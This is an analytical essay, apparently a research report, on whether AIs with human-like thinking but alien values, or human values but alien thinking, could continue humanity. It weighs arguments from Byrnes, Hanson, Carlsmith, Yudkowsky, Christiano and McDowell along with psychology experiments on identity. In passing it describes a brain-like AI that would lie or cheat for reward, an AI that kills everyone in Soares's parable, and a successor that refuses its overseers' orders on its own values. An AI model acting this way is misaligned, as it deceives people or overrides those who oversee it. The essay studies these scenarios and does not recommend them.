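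Byrnes traces much of human decency to two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when the friend suffers. Approval Reward makes her feel good when people she likes or admires think well of her, and over the years it grows into pride, honesty and respect for norms. This is his own hypothesis about the brain, presented as a sketch. If it is roughly right, an AI that used the cortex's methods with a different reward would probably be what he calls a "ruthless sociopath", completely indifferent to people and willing to lie or cheat whenever that helped it get its reward.

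Byrnes's AI is a fairly detailed design for Successor A. It would learn as humans do but pursue different ends. Nobody has built such a system, though. Because values affect attention, it would also know and notice different things from a person after a few years.

Human drives could also lead to unfamiliar ends if someone changed the mixture. An AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, since that would make them feel good. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because it pushes a mind to respect what people want. He would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights, which he thinks humans also have. He also warns that human drives may produce different behaviour in a machine, because they have always operated in human bodies and cultures and at human speed.

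People are often honest partly because they can imagine being caught. Byrnes worries that a mind with no equals might never have to imagine that, and a successor that has inherited the world could be such a mind. He says he went back and forth for a long time on how serious this is. He notes that some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never find out anything. A successor with that kind of pride could keep a promise to residents who had been dead for centuries. But people with unchecked power often behave badly, and a powerful AI with human drives might too.

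### Evidence from psychopathy

Some humans already fit part of this description. People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy, but many plan and argue as well as anyone. If they also understand morality well, a mind can reason as humans do without caring about others as most humans do.

In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser tested whether psychopaths make the same moral judgments as other people. They gave 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers moral dilemmas in which harming someone would do more good than harm overall. Some of the harms required physical contact, like pushing a man to his death to save several others, and some worked at a distance, like throwing a switch. All three groups showed the same pattern, judging the physical harms less permissible. Cima and her colleagues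 concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care about it.

The study was small enough to miss a real difference. With groups of 14 and 35, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment in Psychopathy* (Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) did find differences between 24 imprisoned psychopaths and 24 other prisoners. The psychopaths approved more often of harm at a distance, and those with low anxiety also approved more often of physical harm for the greater good. Another reason for caution is that in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had fabricated or falsified data in research on monkeys, although its findings did not concern this study.

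Other work supports a milder version of the original claim. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 offenders to separate acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that merely break a convention, and their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) pooled the available studies and found a small correlation, about 0.16, between psychopathy and unusual answers to moral dilemmas. Psychopaths' moral judgement therefore seems to differ slightly from other people's, and much less than their conduct does.

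This makes it more plausible that a mind could understand human values without sharing them. But a psychopath only partly resembles Successor A. He wants money, status and excitement, as other people do, but lacks some of the concern for others that restrains them. Successor A has ends that no human has. Psychopathy also affects attention and self-control, so psychopaths differ from other people in more than their concern for others.

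### Ancestors and descendants

Successor A is probably possible, then, at least as a mind with human methods of thinking and few human ends. The best argument that it would also continue humanity starts from our own past. People who lived three thousand years ago had brains like ours but wanted many things that we do not. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Robin Hanson lists what an ancient visitor would miss today, including worship of the old gods, respect for elders and family lineage, obedience to authority, and putting family before romance. Yet we regard ourselves as continuing the humanity of those ancestors. If we are right, perhaps Successor A could continue our humanity without sharing our ends.

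The precedent of the ancients is strongest if "continuing humanity" means that humanity still exists. But we descend from the ancients and share their kind of body and many of their values, as well as their way of thinking, so the precedent cannot show that familiar thinking was what kept humanity going. It is even weaker evidence about whether we have preserved what the ancients had reason to care about, because that depends on how much of what they cared about has survived, which is the point in dispute.

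Hanson also argues, in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, that AIs are our descendants. He defines a person's genes broadly, as whatever parts of the person code for behaviour in them and their descendants. In this sense, he says, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, which they will pass on to the AIs they build. He adds that natural selection does not favour creatures that fight their own descendants for being strange. He compares the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home.

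Natural selection is a poor guide to what anyone should want, since it would favour a fertility doctor who secretly fathered hundreds of his patients' children. Hanson's own definition also makes Successor A a more distant descendant than Successor B, because most of the "genes" on his list are values, and a successor that had given up friendship, art and liberty would carry few of them.

Hanson has another argument, which does not depend on how he defines genes. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

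1. People who worry about AI are much more afraid of future AIs than of future humans. They expect AIs to be likelier to kill people and seize power, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither expectation is correct.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, first notes that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours are not bigots for worrying. Liberal tolerance has always had limits, and it usually appeals to something people share underneath their differences. Most of the disagreement is over the claim that both expectations are wrong. The two thought experiments assume a peaceful succession, so only the expectation about values matters here.

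Hanson rejects that expectation for two reasons. First, he thinks AIs will be more like us than people fear, because companies will design them for roles that humans fill now. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since a system trained to fit into a human economy may not have human values. The argument also doesn't apply to Successor A, whose values differ from ours by definition. Second, Hanson thinks future humans will be less like us than people expect. He says values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, accident and economic growth and hardly at all through argument, and will keep changing with or without AI.

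Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates, but accepts his prediction for the sake of argument. Suppose that people ten generations from now would create a world that seemed worthless to us, even once we fully understood it. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to influence those people's values as well as the AIs', and the danger from AIs would be no more acceptable than before.

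Hanson answers by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of whatever gave it its values. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they had not fixed our values. One traditional answer is that they would, because someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong. Hanson cannot easily give that answer, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

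In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson also says that it would be unfair not to let our descendants choose what they become. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort and does not want to lock in present values. But he points out that choosing who will exist is different from changing the mind of someone who already exists. For example, if a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and somebody diverts it to a button that will create a different person, they have not brainwashed either one.

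Carlsmith's reply shows that even if human descendants will be just as foreign as Successor A, it does not follow that Successor A is nothing to regret. But the reply does not answer the charge of inconsistency. It is inconsistent to mourn Successor A's rule but not that of human descendants with equally distant values, unless partiality to one's own kind is justified in itself.

### What would be missing

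Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the main reason to expect a bad future from a successor with different values. He argues that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. A civilisation with every human value except boredom might find its best experience and repeat it forever. A civilisation that valued everything we do except conscious experience might build a magnificent universe in which nothing is conscious.

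Whether this is right depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the average of the scores, a future with nine at 1 and one at 0 is worth 0.9. If its value is the product of the scores, the same future is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because consciousness and variety seem to multiply the value of everything else, but the survival of old libraries seems more like one item in a sum.

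Successor A keeps both ingredients in his examples. It is conscious by assumption, and if it gets bored as humans do, it will want variety. The argument from fragility is therefore weaker against Successor A than against a complete stranger. But Successor A lacks concern for most of the particular things that people love, and much depends on whether it gives them a little weight or none. An engineer who cared even slightly about dogs would move them before opening the gates, because it would take her almost no effort, but she would have no reason to if she didn't care at all.

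In Lantz's account, Hanson dismisses the usual example of a worthless future, an AI turning everything into paperclips, as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary process would favour. He also doubts that people know which losses they would mind. Someone might accept losing a song as long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop as long as music did, or losing music as long as people still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, answers that she would not like a world where nothing happened except a number in a ledger getting bigger, even though she is not sure what she fundamentally values. Her answer seems right, because people can recognise some futures as empty without a complete theory of what makes a future good.

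A defender of Successor A could appeal to tolerance and say that a mind with strange ends has as much right to the future as we have. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share part of that outlook. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they care about minds in general, however alien, and that a future fixed forever in the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. But they think that most possible minds would not care about others in this way. The wish that very different beings should flourish in their own ways is a human value, which a successor might not have. Anyone who wants a future full of strange and varied minds therefore has a reason not to hand all of it to a mind that does not want such a future.

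Soares illustrates the danger with a parable. An engineer takes comfort in thinking that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, no two alike. Nobody is left to watch them, and the AI itself never had feelings.

Successor A's engineers are conscious and enjoy their work, so the parable does not describe them. By Soares's generous standard, their lives would count in favour of the future they made. But their love of regular curves would not protect another intelligent species that settled beside one of their rivers. A future under Successor A could be good if its goals happened to leave room for others, but its way of thinking would not guarantee that.

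All of these judgements use human standards, which raises the question of whether Successor A would be mistaken or merely different. Street thinks this is a problem for moral realists, because there are so many coherent sets of values, including those of Caligula and of a man who lives to count blades of grass, that believing ours are the true ones is like believing we hold the winning lottery ticket. In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell replies that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how lotteries work, and that nothing similar obliges us to give every set of values an equal chance of being true. Successor A's philosophers could give the same reply in defence of valuing regular rivers. Either way, people deciding what to leave behind have to judge by their own values, after as much reflection as they can manage.

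### When drift becomes replacement

How closely value change between human generations resembles Successor A depends first on how much values have changed. Lantz reports that Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about this. Mowshowitz thinks that an average ancient Greek, once over the shock, would come to endorse most present-day values, including the rejection of slavery. In his view, much ancient worship was a practical bargain, and a Greek who learned that Apollo had nothing to offer would stop worshipping him. Mowshowitz himself would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson answers that people did not see their attitudes to marriage, family, war and death as means to anything else.

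They are partly talking about different things. Many historical changes altered people's beliefs but not their underlying values. A Greek who sacrificed an ox to end a plague and a parent who vaccinates a child both want to protect people from disease. Other changes did alter values. Respectable Romans enjoyed watching men kill each other, and it is not obvious that learning any new fact would have stopped them from enjoying it.

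Attitudes can also change quickly. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. But those who argued for the change appealed to love and fairness, which their opponents valued too. Much of the change consisted of extending old values to more people. Successor A's attitude to rivers does not extend any human value in this way.

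Small changes could still add up to an almost complete replacement of values. Suppose each generation kept a random nine-tenths of the previous generation's values and replaced the rest. After ten generations 35 per cent of the original values would be left, and after fifty only about half of one per cent. Every generation would feel close to its parents, yet the last would be almost as foreign to the first as Successor A is to us. In Parfit's terms, an overlapping chain would make the first and last generations continuous, though they would have hardly any direct connection. Humanity would still exist, but without most of what the first generation cared about.

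Real history does not look like this. About ninety generations separate us from Sophocles's *Antigone*, whose heroine dies because she insists on burying her brother. If values were lost at random at that rate, less than a hundredth of one per cent of hers would survive, but audiences still take her side. Theatres tend to keep the plays that still move people, which weakens the example, but care for the dead, love of children and loyalty to friends appear in nearly every society we know of. Hanson himself says that farming pushed people away from the values of foragers and that wealth has since allowed a partial return, which random drift would not usually produce.

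A likely explanation is that human generations share the innate drives that Byrnes describes. Culture directs sympathy and pride towards different people and achievements, but children in every generation start life with both. Successor A has human methods of learning without those drives, so nothing would pull its values back towards ours. Human biology offers this protection only as long as people don't alter the drives. Descendants who edited sympathy out of their children could end up in the same position as Successor A, even with human bodies and human ancestors.

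A difference in values becomes one of kind rather than degree roughly when the earlier generation, even with full information and unlimited time, could find nothing in its own values to recommend the later generation's. Aristotle defended slavery, but he also cared about justice and about what people are by nature, and someone could have appealed to those concerns to show him that he was wrong. If one of the town's last residents had lived to see the flood, she could have followed every step of the engineer's reasoning about the dam without finding any reason of her own why a curve was worth losing a library. The border is blurred, because two generations may share enough to argue about slavery but too little to argue about honour. If Korsgaard is right, no reflective mind can be completely beyond that border.

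## The successor that wants what we want but thinks in an unfamiliar way

The last resident could have followed all of the Successor A engineer's reasoning and still seen no reason to lose a library. She could not have followed any of Successor B's thinking about the river, but she would have been glad of where it put the books. Whether a mind like Successor B is possible depends partly on what "holding human values" means.

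### Three readings

A mind might want whatever humans happen to want, want the same outcomes as humans, or live by human values itself, as people do.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example of the first reading in 2018. He calls an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what she wants. Suppose it buys her apples because it believes she likes them, but she would have preferred oranges. The AI is still aligned in his sense, because it was trying to do what she wanted. It has no preference of its own about fruit. A mind that wanted the same outcomes as she does would want oranges in her fruit bowl, even if she later changed her mind. A mind that lived by her values would itself like oranges.

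A successor could want what we want in three senses, and the difference matters for friendship, though hardly for fruit. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell mentions someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. A mind that wanted whatever humans want would help him get to his friend, because people want to comfort their friends. A mind that wanted the outcomes humans want would care that somebody comforted the friend and that the friendship lasted, but it would not need to be anyone's friend. A mind that lived by human values would itself miss the party to comfort a friend.

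| What the mind wants | If people stopped wanting friends | If betraying one friend would create two friendships elsewhere | If no humans were left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever humans want | It would stop promoting friendship | It would do whichever people preferred | It would have no living person's wishes to act on |
| The outcomes humans want | It would go on promoting friendship | It would betray the friend | It would look for, or make, other beings who could be friends |
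| To live by human values | It would keep its own friends | It would normally refuse | It would have friends of its own kind |

Adding "nobody betrays a friend" to the outcomes would not repair the second reading, because a mind that wanted as few betrayals as possible would still betray one friend to prevent two other betrayals. The outcome would have to be "I do not betray my friends", and only a mind that has friends can act on that.

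The first reading has a different problem. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A mind that wanted whatever humans want would give some weight to a sadist's wish for a victim. Counting only what people would endorse after reflection removes many such wishes, because many cruel people are ashamed of their cruelty, but it would keep those of the coherent Caligula, who would still endorse them.

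In the story of the river, Successor B raises its own young and keeps its own promises, so it fits the third reading, which is the hardest to satisfy.

### Cruel, kind and dignified

Successor B has to recognise kindness and cruelty before it can be kind and avoid cruelty. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate a thing but describe it very little. A judge who calls a prison sentence bad may think it too harsh or too lenient, but if she calls it cruel, we also know that she thinks it too harsh.

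Dignity is also a thick concept. Successor B left the graves where they were and built a wall around them. It could have moved the bodies uphill with the books, where they would have been safer. Some residents might have found that considerate, while others might have thought it undignified to dig up their parents because of a drainage problem. Successor B could not have learned which of them was right by surveying the ground.

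McDowell thinks that a kind person has something like a perceptual ability. She can reliably see when a situation calls for kindness, and what she sees is her whole reason for acting. He doubts that rules could replace this ability, because however subtle they were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. A kind person must also be sensitive to fairness. Sometimes one person has a right to something that would upset another, and someone who noticed only hurt feelings would get such cases wrong. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all.

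Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes two examples from other philosophers. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain by putting a needle in someone's spine is not being cruel. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing might be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

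In a paper of 1981, McDowell used such concepts to argue against separating facts from attitudes. He imagined an outsider who does not understand what a community cares about and tries to learn its moral words. Applied to cruelty, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" combined a neutral description with a negative attitude, an outsider could learn exactly which acts are cruel without understanding what people have against them.
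2. No outsider could do that.
3. So "cruel" does not divide into a neutral description and an attitude.

Some philosophers reject the first step. They think "cruel" could combine a description with an attitude even if the description alone did not settle which acts are cruel. The second step matters more for Successor B because it concerns whether an outsider can learn the pattern at all. Its defenders say that cruel acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. Väyrynen formulates this claim, known as shapelessness, as the view that the things an evaluative term applies to share no real similarity that can be stated independently in non-evaluative terms. This includes similarities that people might discover by investigation as well as those contained in the word's meaning. If shapelessness is true, someone who knew cruel acts only as movements, sounds and injuries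 would see a random collection and would not know which other acts to count as cruel.

People do continue it, and mostly agree on how. To explain this, McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and believes he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers were all correct, so they could not have revealed the difference. McDowell thinks that only a shared form of life keeps the rest of us in agreement. This includes our interests and feelings, what we find funny, and which things strike us as similar.

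Learning from examples depends heavily on this sense of similarity. Suppose Successor B described every act by twenty yes-or-no features, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of act. If it had learned the correct label for a thousand of them, 1,047,576 kinds would remain, and each could be cruel or not. The number of rules that fit everything it had learned would be 2 to the power of 1,047,576. A child learns from far fewer examples because most of those rules would never occur to her, but Successor B may not find the same rules natural.

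### Learning the pattern from outside

Unlike McDowell's outsider, Successor B cares about cruelty as much as anyone does. It lacks only the human way of thinking, so the argument counts against it only if caring about cruelty, or recognising it, requires a humanlike mind.

In a passage quoted in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* (Koons, 2001), McDowell also accepts that an outsider could predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration for the acts in question. He doubts only that she could do so without trying to make sense of that admiration. For example, an atheist historian can learn what counted as sacrilege in a medieval town if she works out what the townspeople held sacred and why.

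Koons reads McDowell as making the stronger claim that only creatures with our emotional nature can follow our moral concepts, and he argues against it. He accepts shapelessness but thinks it shows only that people need the concept of cruelty to pick out cruel acts, not that they need any particular feelings to acquire the concept. He compares it to the concept of belief. Very different machines might have beliefs, and their states might have nothing else in common, yet nobody needs a special emotion to recognise a belief.

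Väyrynen notes that "horse", "red" and "painful", among other words, are also very hard to define in other terms. The difficulty of defining "cruel" may therefore have nothing special to do with values. If an unfamiliar mind can learn to recognise horses without a definition, the lack of a definition alone would not stop it from recognising cruelty.

Someone who rejects the values behind a concept can still learn it. Koons borrows a case from the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, who imagines a fiercely proud tribe with the word "plonk". Calling a man plonk implies that his interests count for no more than an animal's. To use the word correctly, an outsider has to know what the tribe's members take pride in and how that pride guides their use of the word, but she doesn't have to believe they are superior.

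Knowing a concept also differs from being moved by it. Koons mentions Robert Harris, who killed for the thrill of it, knew that it was wrong and did not care. Successful con artists and interrogators understand feelings they do not share. McDowell could reply that such people never see quite what a kind person sees. Following Aristotle, he thinks that when people fail to act well, a competing desire has clouded their view of the situation. When a kind person at a party notices her friend's distress, she does not weigh it against the party, because the party no longer seems to be a reason to stay. Even if this describes kindness well, a con artist can still predict which acts people will call cruel, which is all that Koons's argument requires.

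These cases support the argument for Successor B less than they first appear to. Harris and the con artists are human, with human senses and memories, and they grew up among people who used these words. They show that someone can recognize what counts as cruel without sharing the concern behind the word. Successor B has that concern but not the human way of thinking, and these cases don't show what happens when the human way of thinking is missing.

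Koons imagines a closer comparison, a race that perceives by echo, as bats do, and cannot see colour. When a woman blushes, its members notice no change and cannot be persuaded of one, but Koons holds that she has still blushed. Such creatures could learn about embarrassment in other ways, perhaps by hearing her pulse quicken or her voice catch. Successor B might likewise recognise an insult through quantities that no human attends to. It would have to learn which combinations matter, and might need many more corrections than a child does.

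As long as humans were alive, Successor B could ask them about dignity and defer to their answers. Koons also imagines a similar case, in which Martians have a moral concept, Φ, that humans cannot grasp. Occasionally a human does something that is Φ, and all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. Humans cannot predict which acts will be Φ, but they can heed a Martian's warning, and Koons thinks it would be wrong not to. After the last resident died, Successor B would have to rely on what it had learned. People might also find it hard to check in advance how well it had learned, because less humanlike motivations are harder for humans to predict in new cases, as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes.

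McDowell's argument makes Successor B harder to build but does not show that it is impossible. Koons keeps one of McDowell's requirements, that a moral agent must have emotions, but he thinks that emotions no human has ever felt could satisfy it. Successor B can meet that requirement if something in it makes a dog's danger matter to it, even if this does not feel like pity.

### Wanting good things and being someone who matters

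In a 2018 essay on which AIs would make good successors, Christiano distinguishes whether an AI has preferences whose satisfaction we regard as morally desirable from whether it is a moral patient. Sympathetic people tend to confuse the two. Someone can argue persuasively that we should care about an AI's welfare and then assume that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Christiano thinks the AI's preferences matter more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient.

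Successor A's engineers show why the two properties differ. They are conscious and their suffering would matter, but they want a river with regular curves. Christiano's own example is an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising profit. He thinks this is just as realistic as what people who compare AIs to children expect, which is that AIs will spread through the universe making some strange art of their own. The automated company might also be much better than humans at seeming human, in which case anyone who objected would look like a monster.

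He defines a good successor by comparing handing the world to the AI in question with taking a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to offer a future worth at least about that much.

An aligned AI easily qualifies as a good successor, since handing it the world gives up no control. Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs might qualify too. One candidate is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of Earth. He suspects that the moral value of its lives would not depend on small details, such as whether the simulated planets were 10 per cent smaller than real ones. He guesses that good but unaligned successors could recover 25 per cent of the value that the world would lose by failing at alignment, but says that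 with more thought the figure might fall to 0 or rise above 90. He still prefers an aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible.

Successor B's place in this scheme depends on how it holds human values. If it wants whatever humans want, it is aligned. If it lives by human values itself, it might refuse an order to drown the dogs, which would make it unaligned in Christiano's sense but still a good successor. It is easy to overlook this possibility if you imagine every unaligned AI as a machine that wants only paperclips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes much of the pessimism about such AIs to that stereotype, partly on the basis of a Twitter poll, though a poll can only show what people imagine, not what an unaligned AI would want.

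### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a way for something quite unlike a person to pursue human values. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his request but follow what he would have asked for if he had known.

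The AI would act on these improved wishes only where different people's wishes agreed, which is why Yudkowsky calls them coherent. It would save the library if nearly everyone would want that after reflection, but if people would still disagree about moving the graves, it would have no common wish to act on. Requiring agreement also reduces the problem of sadists, because one Caligula's wish for victims would conflict with everybody else's wishes, though it would not help if most people turned out to be like Caligula after reflection.

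Yudkowsky thought of the machine as a powerful process for reaching goals, and in later essays he hoped to build it without making it conscious. It would have preferences worth satisfying without being a moral patient, so it differs from Successor B, which is conscious by assumption. Nobody has built such a machine, and people's reflections might never converge. The machine would also need a detailed model of how humans think, and Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a person. In that case, the machine would contain humanlike minds, even though its own thinking could be as unfamiliar as Successor B's.

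People today might not recognise the result as theirs. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, considers a similar worry about AIs that pursue what is truly good. It replies that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so the AIs only have to do better than that, and that human values will change greatly with or without them. It also suggests a bargain in which present values would govern nearby space and AIs would use distant space for whatever is most valuable. Finally, many philosophers think that what is objectively valuable is just what we would want if we were ideally reflective.

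The bargain requires living people as one party, so it could not protect the values of an extinct humanity. The point about ideal reflection would reassure only someone who trusted the AI to have reflected properly. A woman told that her wiser self would want to empty the library might reasonably suspect a mistake.

### Guardian, parent or heir

Successor B may not be a successor to humanity even if it knows what cruelty is and hates it. The following dilemma is original to this report.

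- If Successor B serves living humans, it is their guardian, and humanity has not yet needed a successor.
- If it creates humanlike beings so that friendship and music will go on, those beings are the successors.
- If it lives out love, humour and music itself, it may need humanlike capacities, and its thinking is then less unfamiliar than the thought experiment requires.

While the last residents were alive, Successor B may already have been running the waterworks and settling their disputes. But humanity was still continuing in the residents, in the ordinary way. Managing their affairs well would not have made Successor B their heir, just as a nurse does not become an old man's heir by managing his household well.

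The guardian's position changes once the residents have died. It can carry out their last wishes, including looking after the graves, as an executor would. But the residents cannot have left instructions for everything that might happen in the next million years, so the guardian will eventually have to decide something by its own judgement. It then becomes more like a regent who goes on ruling after the child king has died. The guardian also still has the stray dogs to look after. If it does this because it cares about them, it is living by a human value, even with no humans left.

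Making a conscious mind that exists only to serve also raises a moral difficulty. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Dale and Saad mention that such systems may have rights that aligning them would violate. A guardian might enjoy its work, as some nurses do. But people who took their own values seriously would probably want it to have a life of its own too, and it could then carry on after them as more than a guardian.

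Suppose that Successor B wants there to be friendship and music, and grows people from stored embryos or builds minds that work like ours. The new people would have a better claim than Successor B to continue humanity in all three senses. They would be more likely to count as humanity going on, they would preserve more of what earlier people cared about, and much of what was good about the future would happen in their lives. Successor B would be something like their parent, and if it stayed in charge of them, it would be a guardian again.

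But a mind with human values might not make new people. In the story, humans chose over many generations to have fewer children, and Successor B might think it should respect that choice. Most people who value friendship feel no duty to bring more friends into existence. Only a mind that treated friendship as a quantity to increase would have to start growing embryos, and such a mind would not value friendship the way humans do.

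The remaining possibility is that Successor B lives out human values itself. How much it would have to think like a human depends on the value. Loving someone means, roughly, wanting her life to go well for her own sake, caring about her in particular and not just about someone like her, and minding if she is lost. This requires keeping track of an individual over time, but not inner speech or memories that replay the past. Successor B seems capable of such love, since it loves its young and stays loyal to particular people who have died.

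Music is a harder case than love. A listener hears a melody because she remembers the notes just played and expects the next one. Successor B considers the whole valley at once. If it took in a symphony the same way, it might know every relation between the notes and never wait for the final chord. Humour falls between love and music. Many jokes set up an expectation and then break it, and any mind that does not know everything has expectations that can fail. Successor B could enjoy its own surprises, but it is hard to say whether it would find them funny or feel some other pleasure instead.

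In Marr's terms, love seems to require likeness only at the top level. A mind must do what a lover does, but it can use other methods. With music, part of the value lies in the method, because people want to hear a tune one note after another, not just know how it goes. A mind can therefore live out some human values while thinking very differently from us, but for others, such as the enjoyment of music, it would have to take things in as humans do, at least while listening.

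A mind can hold human values without living out every one of them. A woman born deaf may never hear a symphony, but she can be glad that others do and give money to an orchestra, and nobody doubts that her values are human. Successor B could keep the scores in the library in the same spirit. But the deaf woman lives among people who can hear, while Successor B's world might have no listeners.

### Values that any mind could realise

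One way out of the dilemma is to rely on values that don't seem to require a particular kind of mind, such as knowledge, fairness and the absence of suffering. If these values made up enough of what humans care about, Successor B could be a successor in its own right without becoming humanlike.

Knowledge is the most promising of them. Successor B may understand the valley better than any human did, and knowledge doesn't require human words. It would still have to want knowledge for its own sake, as people do.

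Fairness depends on values more than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by the philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, in which to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, without specifying those features. To decide how much stone should go to the graves and how much to its young, Successor B has to know whether need, equal shares or a promise matters most. It can work that out because it shares our values, whereas a stranger with different values could not do so from the word "fair". Fairness is therefore open to minds that think in unfamiliar ways, but not to every possible mind. If McDowell is right that nobody fully has one virtue without the rest, Successor B will also need some sensitivity to feelings before it can be completely fair.

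The absence of suffering is the easiest of these goods to achieve and the least useful here. A lifeless planet has no suffering, and Successor B could end the dogs' suffering by killing them painlessly. Preventing suffering is therefore no reason to have a successor. It should limit how a successor pursues other goods, but it cannot replace them.

Affection and play are also important human values, and a world with only knowledge, fairness and freedom from pain would lack both. Successor B has affection, because it loves its young. It may also be capable of play, since play is doing something for its own sake, often under rules the players have made up. Its young could play with quantities that have no names, in games no human would recognise.

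This solution therefore works, but it needs more than the three universal-looking values. Successor B has to love particular beings and do some things for their own sake, so its mind must resemble ours in what it can do, though its methods can be strange. It may still have no music or jokes, and how bad that would be depends on whether lacking one value makes the others less valuable. A musician among the last residents might have asked Successor B to learn to listen to music, but a town with affection, learning, fairness and incomprehensible games would probably still be worth having without it.

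## What experiments on identity show about values and thinking

Many people have watched a parent or spouse change and wondered whether this was still the same person, but few have an opinion about what humanity would have to keep to continue. Psychologists study judgements about personal identity by describing someone who loses one part of his mind and asking whether he is still himself. Some of these losses affect how he thinks and others affect what he cares about, so the answers are indirect evidence about whether people would see more of humanity in Successor A or in Successor B.

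### Which losses change a person most

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) describes five such experiments on Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash in 2049. Each person read one of five endings, then rated the claim that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

| What Jim lost | Average rating |
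|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Only the loss of conscience took the average past the neutral point of 4. When people explained their answers, 61 per cent of those who had read about the lost conscience said that morality makes a person who he is, while 34 per cent of those who had read about amnesia said the same of memory.

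In another experiment, 79 people imagined seeing a friend for the first time in forty years and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his true self, on a scale from 0 to 100. Moral changes, such as becoming cruel or generous, averaged 62.3, compared with 45.3 for personality, 38.1 for basic cognition, 36.1 for memory, 31.1 for preferences and 29.7 for perception. Basic cognition, which covered attention, planning and learning new skills, is the closest of these categories to what separates Successor B from a human.

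The low score for preferences shows that people do not treat everything a person wants as essential to who that person is. A friend who had come to hate gardening scored 18.5, while one whose attention span had got worse scored 44.6. If Successor A had ordinary human values plus a love of regular rivers, people might regard that love as a hobby. Its indifference to the dogs and the graves would bother them much more.

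People also cared about some ways of thinking because of what they were used for. In a third experiment, 209 people rated pills that would each remove one trait. On average, they said that a pill that stopped someone recognising celebrities would change him by 18.9 per cent, and one that stopped him recognising his loved ones by 69.0 per cent, although the mental fault is much the same. Losing memories of commuting scored 21.7, against 53.4 for cherished memories of time with parents. Successor B keeps its promise to the last residents but does not remember them by replaying scenes. These answers suggest that people would care more about the promise than about how Successor B remembers.

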